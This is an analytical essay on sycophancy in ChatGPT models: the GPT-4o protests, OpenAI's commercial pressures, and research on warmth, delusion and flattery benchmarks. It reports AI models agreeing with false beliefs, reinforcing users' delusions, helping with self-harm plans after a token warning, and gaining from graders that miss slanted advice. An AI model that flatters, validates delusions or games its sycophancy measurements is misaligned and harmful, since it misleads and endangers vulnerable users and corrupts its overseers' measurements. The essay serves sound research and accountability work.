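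Other posts are harder to interpret. Users praised GPT-4o for supporting them without judgement, which could mean that it was kind when they were depressed or that it never told them their plans were bad. One person complained that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions and added, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." These users may not have known how much of the comfort came from GPT-4o's manner and how much from its agreement. After all, people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called a chatbot objective when it merely took their side.

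Lai attributes the protest to the loss of choice. To test this, Lai used word lists to score how strongly each post described that loss and to find posts that mentioned rights or consent. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. Language about grief and friendship showed no such pattern.

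Lai concludes that taking away users' choice of model was a key catalyst of the protest. But 31 posts are weak evidence for this, and people who write "forced" are likely to bring up rights whatever made them angry. Searches using word lists found explicit complaints about lost choice in only about 5 per cent of posts, though they missed some. Still, if choice was the main grievance, OpenAI could address it by putting GPT-4o back in the menu, without making ChatGPT more sycophantic for anyone else.

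The study also helps explain why the protesters complained instead of leaving. A user who had named his chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." He could not take Rui to a competitor, because to him Rui existed only in GPT-4o. Lai found relatively few posts about moving to another service. Because of this kind of attachment, a company that changes a chatbot people love gets plenty of complaints but perhaps not many cancellations.

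### Code Orange

Even after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, Altman got so many questions about it on an October livestream that he remarked on the number. The Decoder quotes him as calling it a model "some users really love" and one that was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by the middle of that month, Altman was ready to accommodate people who found GPT-5 cold. He announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which the reporters took to mean that ChatGPT could be a friend again. Customers could now pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations.

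The protest also affected ChatGPT's main model, which everyone else used. OpenAI says that feedback from the subscribers who had wanted GPT-4o back, whom it calls a subset of its paying customers, "directly shaped" the next versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company says it improved their personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

Also in October, Turley declared the "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

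In October, the head of ChatGPT told his staff that users were not taking to the product, which by then was the less flattering model. This is the most direct evidence so far of what OpenAI's managers thought the market wanted. In April, outsiders could only guess whether customers' reactions threatened the business. Market pressure is supposed to make a company fix a sycophantic chatbot, but here it was pushing OpenAI to make a less sycophantic one more appealing.

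The message doesn't prove that OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT more sycophantic. The reporters paraphrase the sentence about users and don't say whether Turley blamed GPT-5's manner or some other weakness. A company can also attract 5 per cent more users with faster answers or better pictures. But a manager with that target and many complaints about coldness has an obvious reason to try a friendlier personality. Whether that is harmless depends on whether a chatbot can become warmer without becoming more agreeable.

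### Whether warmth makes a chatbot more sycophantic

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then compared the retrained models with the originals on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

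The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The difference was 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief, and 12.1 points when the user expressed an emotion as well. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects him, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

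Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. This suggests that the warmth, rather than the further training itself, caused the warm models' additional errors.

Instructing a model to be warm seems to harm its reliability less than training it to be warm. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested two models with a system prompt telling them to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training, though one model's error rate still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. If ChatGPT's warmth settings work by adding similar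 instructions, they may be safer than a model trained to be warm, but they would still carry some risk.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute that warmth was to blame. They argue that warm models should be compared with models trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They trained three small models this way, and these lost about as much accuracy as models trained on warm replies, or more. On a test of sycophancy, the warm version did slightly worse than the neutral version for one model and slightly better for the other two. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is training on chat transcripts that differ a good deal from the test questions.

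Shi and colleagues' sycophancy result is less reassuring than it sounds, because even before the extra training the three models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4 to 6 per cent of the time, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the cold models, which learned from the same kind of transcripts without losing accuracy. Both groups may be partly right. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations (15,870 against 1,617) on models with about 8 billion parameters, and that much extra training could hurt a small model's performance enough to hide the effect of tone.

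Shi and colleagues defend warmth in chatbots, but their second experiment suggests that it matters where a chatbot is warm. They built a smaller set of training examples that resembled the tests and wrote two versions of the answers. One was warm throughout. The other was direct about mathematics, firm where the user was inviting agreement, and warm only where someone needed emotional support. The honesty score measured whether a model under pressure contradicted the beliefs it otherwise stated. Training on the answers that were warm throughout lowered this score by 9 to 23 points in all three models. With the varied tone, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20.

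Neither group measured the kind of slanted advice the candle-maker got, since most of their questions had a right answer. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. A language model plays a user who brings up an everyday problem and, over five messages, presses for the answer he wants. A second model then grades the chatbot separately for sycophancy and for how it treats the user's feelings. The chatbot fails on feelings if it ignores what the user has shared, distorts it or overrides his choices. The chatbot can sympathise with the user and still disagree without losing marks on either count.

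The researchers ran the test on eight recent models, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to prioritize accuracy. For four of the models, they also tried instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives the share of conversations that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed.

| Instructions | Gemini: sycophancy | Gemini: feelings | Astra: sycophancy | Astra: feelings |
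|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling the models to be accurate made them much less sycophantic but also colder. OpenAI could similarly have removed some ordinary sympathy along with the flattery when it built GPT-5, though Pulipaka and colleagues tested neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4o. If so, many of the #Keep4o complaints were reasonable, and OpenAI could have met them without bringing the sycophancy back.

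The third set of instructions removed more than half of the sycophancy without making the chatbot colder. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own grading rules, so other tests would probably show a smaller benefit. The instructions also left more sycophancy than instructions aimed at accuracy alone. A company can apparently come close to making its chatbot both warm and honest, but it has to aim for both. If it only measures whether people have stopped calling the chatbot cold, it won't notice when the chatbot starts agreeing with them too much.

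When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it described the improved personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 without mentioning sycophancy. It did promise fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". Many chatbot answers are overly cautious or preachy, but the candle-maker might well say the same of a paragraph about his savings.

### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded that Altman retire instead. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who said the model had once talked him out of suicide, told The Wall Street Journal that "getting rid of it is evil". OpenAI went ahead, less than four months after Altman had promised paying adults that they could keep it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers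 kept GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

OpenAI's official reason was that hardly anyone still used the model. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder points out that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If, say, 5 per cent of users paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers. Even 2 per cent is a small share for a model that people had fought so hard to keep.

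The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests another reason. According to The Decoder, the officials who found GPT-4o's harms hard to contain preferred to move people to safer models. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over the model by then, but did not mention the harms or the lawsuits in its announcement.

Low use would have been enough reason to retire GPT-4o. On the same day, OpenAI retired several other models that nobody was suing it over or petitioning to save, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, as well as the original GPT-5, which people had found cold. But the two reasons are hard to separate, because OpenAI had helped to reduce GPT-4o's use. It had taken the model away from free users, made another model the default and given the newer models some of the qualities people missed. If officials wanted customers to move to safer models, the usage figure of 0.1 per cent shows that they succeeded.

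The retirement makes it harder to argue that customers will always force a company to restore a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August after users complained, but retired it in February despite their complaints. Commercial motives alone could explain both decisions. In August, the protesters had no good substitute and might have cancelled. By February, so few people used GPT-4o that losing all of them would hardly have affected a target of 5 per cent growth. Concern about harm could explain the retirement equally well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI brought the model back in August, after reports of psychotic episodes among users had already appeared.

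The record also doesn't show whether customers came to accept a less flattering chatbot or waited until OpenAI gave them a more pleasing one. OpenAI could find out from the share of subscribers who chose GPT-4o each week between August and January. If most of GPT-4o's users left while the original GPT-5 was the alternative, they probably got used to less validation, which would fit the hopeful reading. If they stayed until GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 arrived, they may have switched because the new versions had the warmth they missed, and someone would have to check how much of GPT-4o's sycophancy had returned with that warmth.

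## Why later versions became less sycophantic

Subscribers had found GPT-5 cold. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were warmer, which could have brought back GPT-4o's sycophancy. But when researchers gave GPT-5.2 and the original GPT-4o the same conversation with a deluded man, GPT-4o often joined in his delusions and GPT-5.2 almost never did. ChatGPT had clearly improved with users like him. It is less clear whether it also gave more balanced advice on everyday questions, or why OpenAI changed it.

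### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model on 7 August, measures sycophancy in two ways. OpenAI first tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT use and could draw out a bad reply. Lower scores were better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests on real users. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

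OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two thirds must come from the A/B tests, since the fall on the fixed messages was 64 per cent. The result is more impressive because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with that summer's GPT-4o rather than with HH. The summer version also had an adjusted system prompt, which OpenAI's accounts in the spring had left unclear. But OpenAI gives only the relative fall, so sycophancy might have dropped from 10 per cent of replies to 3 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The company also doesn't say what it counted as sycophancy.

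To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI says it scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. This discouraged the model from pleasing users too much, whereas in April OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing them. The method resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later proposed.

According to Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. These figures don't measure sycophancy, because a reply can follow the policies and still be sycophantic, for instance by giving a helpline number and agreeing that the user's family is entirely to blame. The test also covers only conversations about self-harm, so it would not include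 the candle-maker's question.

Cutting failures from 14 in 100 replies to 1 is still a large improvement. But if each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking the policies, someone who received 50 replies would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one that did. Fewer people would be affected if failures cluster in a few difficult conversations, as they probably do.

### What outside researchers found

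Outside tests confirm that ChatGPT improved, but suggest that this took more than one step. In September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out, a researcher talked to it in ChatGPT for 116 turns while posing as "Lee", an invented man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-5 took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee record evidence for his theory, although it was already less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests.

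Kirgis and colleagues found signs of a second change. In mid-August, Spiral-Bench had recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from GPT-5 on 14 prompts. When the researchers repeated the test with those prompts through the API in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same.

OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, which led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards for distressed users. The update is the most likely explanation for the reversal, though Kirgis and colleagues did not establish the cause.

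Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), who had written Lee's part of the conversation, then used it to test other models in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. They gave five models either the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, followed by messages in which Lee, for example, proposed stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Human raters scored how far each reply accepted his delusions, added to them, helped him act on them or made misleading claims about the AI. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o averaged 1.51 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12.

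GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 once it had the first 50 turns. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for not having redirected Lee earlier. However, Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message, and tested only one fictional user, Lee. They also used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they describe as much less flattering than later ones, so the test does not compare GPT-5.2 with GG.

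*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fictional user with 18 real ones who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers took 589 stretches of these users' conversations, gave a model everything up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged the replies for 16 behaviours, and its judgements matched those of human annotators about 78 per cent of the time. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

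| Test | What it scored | GPT-4o | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed messages | Sycophancy, undefined | 0.145 | 0.052 (GPT-5) |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Overt praise or sycophancy | 1.66 | Just under 1 (GPT-5) |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Raising the emotional or narrative stakes | 1.73 | 0.28 (GPT-5) |
| Moore and colleagues | Sycophancy, such as calling the user's ideas hugely significant | 35.5% | About 21% (GPT-5.4) |
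| Moore and colleagues | Delusional replies | 50.3% | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Risky replies to delusions | 1.51 | 0.12 (GPT-5.2) |

Each row compares two models on the same test, but the scales differ between rows. Flattery fell by about 40 per cent in the tests by Kirgis and by Moore, while the more dangerous behaviours fell by 69 per cent or more. Kirgis and colleagues still found nearly one sycophantic remark per reply from GPT-5, which was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was about as sycophantic as GPT-4 Turbo, a model older than GPT-4o, so on that measure OpenAI had only reversed an earlier increase.

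By the summer of 2025, these delusions were no longer hidden. Users had often been delighted with the conversations, but relatives, journalists and lawyers had since read the transcripts. So even if companies correct only what users can see, flattery need not have fallen most.

In the largest of these tests, which covers the newest models, the AI behavior nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that leading models had become far less likely to reinforce delusions. Digital Trends reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the improved models and was also less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence. Sol was OpenAI's flagship from July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

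### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI kept the promises that outsiders can check most easily. Engadget reported in April 2025 that the company would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy, and it did so with a new reward signal. There is at least some evidence that it kept most of its other promises.

| Promise from spring 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | Kept for GPT-5, with published scores |
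| Offer several personalities | Kept by October 2025 |
| Give personal advice more weight in safety work | Partly kept, first for users in distress and later for everyday problems |
| Announce and explain even subtle updates | Kept for the October 2025 update, doubtful for others |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear |
| Let volunteers try some updates and comment on them | Unclear |
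| Let behaviour problems block a launch | Hard for outsiders to check |

The work on personal advice widened over time. In 2026, OpenAI consulted more than 80 licensed experts for a test that also covers relationships and ordinary stress, according to Digital Trends. This test is closer to the candle-maker's situation than one on self-harm, but it assesses whether the chatbot asks good questions, recognises urgency and points people towards human help. A chatbot could do all three and still give him a one-sided view of his business.

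OpenAI published a comparison of the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, which is more than it did for most changes to GPT-4o. But Kirgis and colleagues complain that companies often change models without announcing it, and in 2026 other researchers suspected that this had happened even to a copy of GPT-4o that was supposed to stay the same.

OpenAI has not said how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much weight it now gives to clicks. It still learns from users' immediate preferences. GPT-5 has a router, a program that sends each question to either the fast model or the reasoning model, and OpenAI trains it partly on which responses people prefer and when they switch models. This probably has little effect on sycophancy, because the two models had similar sycophancy scores.

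The promise to block launches is the hardest to verify. If OpenAI dropped a model because staff objected to its manner, the public might never hear of it. A harmless release might mean that the company kept its promise or that nobody had objected.

### What pushed OpenAI to change

Later versions became less sycophantic in August and handled delusions better in October. These changes need separate explanations because customers had complained loudly about flattery but much less about delusions.

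User complaints have the best-documented link to the August change. OpenAI begins its account of GPT-5's sycophancy training with the April rollback, explains why rewriting the system prompt was not enough, and then describes the new reward signal. Users' ridicule had helped force that rollback. OpenAI does not say that ridicule led to the new training, and staff who had disliked HH before its release may have wanted the training anyway. After August, the loudest customers were asking for GPT-4o back and Turley was worried about losing users, so customer pressure does little to explain the October update.

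OpenAI's safety researchers had already studied heavy users in autumn 2024, and when GPT-5 came out the company said it was already consulting clinicians and other researchers about emotional dependency and distress. This work explains how OpenAI could make the October update, but not why managers acted on it then, since the earlier research had not stopped them from releasing HH. OpenAI also wrote in August that such cases appeared to be rare, which does not suggest great urgency.

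Press investigations may have contributed to the changes. Kirgis and colleagues describe a trickle of reports about chatbots and delusions that "became a flood" in the summer of 2025. The New York Times article about spiralling users appeared in June, early enough to affect both changes. But OpenAI does not mention news coverage in explaining either change, and much of GPT-5's training may already have taken place by June. The case that the press had an influence rests on the timing and on managers' reading about these users.

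Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August. Their complaint criticises the testing described in the GPT-5 system card, so the suit cannot have caused the improvement reported there. It could have influenced the October update, which came five or six weeks later. OpenAI traces that update to work it had announced on 7 August, so the suit did not start the work, but it may have sped it up or expanded it. A company defending itself in court has good reason not to write that a lawsuit made it fix its product, so messages between managers from those weeks would be better evidence.

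The suit also concerns a wider problem than the April update. Adam died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so he had talked only to earlier versions of ChatGPT, and withdrawing HH did not make those versions safer.

More families sued in November 2025, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, probably too soon for the November suits to have changed it much. They are more likely to have influenced the 2026 models, though the only evidence for this is the order of events.

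Lawsuits can make a flattering chatbot unprofitable even when customers like it. Suppose a more validating chatbot would bring in an extra $20 million a year but lead to five more lawsuits costing $5 million each. Releasing it would lose the company $5 million, although an A/B test would show only the extra revenue. The candle-maker is unlikely to add to these legal costs, because he would struggle to prove that ChatGPT caused his loss, and few lawyers would take a case over one failed business. Fear of lawsuits would therefore push a company to reduce severe harm more than everyday slant, which is consistent with the test results.

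Public authorities mostly acted later. Moore and colleagues count five congressional hearings in 2025 on chatbots and mental health, and report that 42 states demanded safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". Forty-two attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records in June 2026, ten months after GPT-5 came out. Florida had filed its own suit by August 2026, according to Axios. None of this is evidence about why OpenAI changed its models in 2025, though the subpoenaed records might be.

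There is even less evidence that new laws made later versions less sycophantic. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* notes that some governments were tightening their rules, but OpenAI credits the October update to its work with clinicians and doesn't mention a legal requirement when introducing it.

Competition is a poor explanation for the improvement, judging by OpenAI's competitors. Nicholls and colleagues also tested three rival models released within a month of GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.26 for risk, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.60 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.91, both worse than the old GPT-4o. If customers had been leaving chatbots that reinforced delusions, Google and xAI would have had the same reason as OpenAI to fix theirs.

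Public scrutiny fits the pattern somewhat better. Reporters had written extensively about ChatGPT, but their coverage of delusions had largely left out Grok. Anthropic seems to have acted partly on its own standards, since it tracked encouragement of delusions in its published safety tests. This comparison covers four companies that differ in many other ways, so it can only suggest that press and legal attention mattered. By August 2026, Google was also facing lawsuits over suicides, so its later models would be a useful further test.

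### Is the remaining sycophancy smaller or harder to see?

In conversations about delusions, the improvement goes well beyond tone. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the user's beliefs, and found that the two did not consistently rise and fall together. The original GPT-4o praised Lee only mildly and was the least warm of the five models, yet it strongly validated his beliefs. GPT-5.2 usually refused to accept them, a change OpenAI could not have achieved by removing compliments.

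How well OpenAI's sycophancy score measures the change in everyday advice depends on which kinds of sycophancy it detects. Suppose that out of 100 replies, GPT-4o gave 10 that were openly flattering and 10 that were slanted without being flattering. A grader that catches 90 per cent of the flattering replies and 20 per cent of the slanted ones would flag 11. If training removed nine of the flattering replies and none of the slanted ones, the grader would flag about three. Measured sycophancy would have fallen by 74 per cent, much as OpenAI reported, but actual sycophancy would have fallen by only 45 per cent.

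These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's grader may be much better at catching slant. But training against any grader rewards a model for whatever the grader misses. If the company used a similar grader to test the finished model, the test would miss the same things.

Test results are less encouraging for the substance of ordinary advice than for delusions. Newer models were no more balanced than older ones in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, even GPT-6 Astra gave in to pressure from users in more than a quarter of conversations.

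Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on advice questions and accounts of bad behaviour. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51 per cent of cases on average. The researchers consider this kind of sycophancy harder to detect because there is no objective fact to check it against. These averages show that the problem was widespread among models of that generation, but not whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

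Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has become less sycophantic. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some people on Reddit say it flatters them much less, some say it is as bad as ever, and others think the flattery has become harder to detect. The article's writer told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed "with part of that". In a new conversation, she said that social media had made people lonelier, and it answered "Broadly, yes." The difference could be sycophancy, or ChatGPT might have had better evidence for the second claim. A user who made only one of these claims would have had no reason to suspect sycophancy.

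A reply can also give a sensible warning and then help with the harmful plan. Transluce found that replies increasingly mixed helpful and harmful content. A chatbot might urge a distressed user to seek support and then write the farewell note he asked for. This is better than writing the note without comment, but a test that only checks for the warning would pass the reply. Similarly, the candle-maker might get a sentence about his savings and then a confident resignation letter.

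Long conversations remain a weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. Moore and colleagues found that putting 350 earlier messages before a conversation raised the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Every 100 extra messages made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more common but did not measurably change sycophancy.

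This seems to contradict the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer as Lee's conversation went on, but both the models and the conversations were different. Lee's delusions grew steadily more obvious, so a longer history gave GPT-5.2 stronger evidence that he was ill. Real people also talk about work, family and dinner, and hundreds of such messages may make a dangerous belief harder to recognise.

None of these tests of long conversations included ChatGPT's memory. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which carry nothing over between conversations, and Moore and colleagues warn that leaving out memory may have made their results look too good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a short profile of the user made all 14 of their models more sycophantic. If the candle-maker has been telling ChatGPT for months how much he hates his job, its memory will indicate which answer he wants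 before he asks whether to leave.
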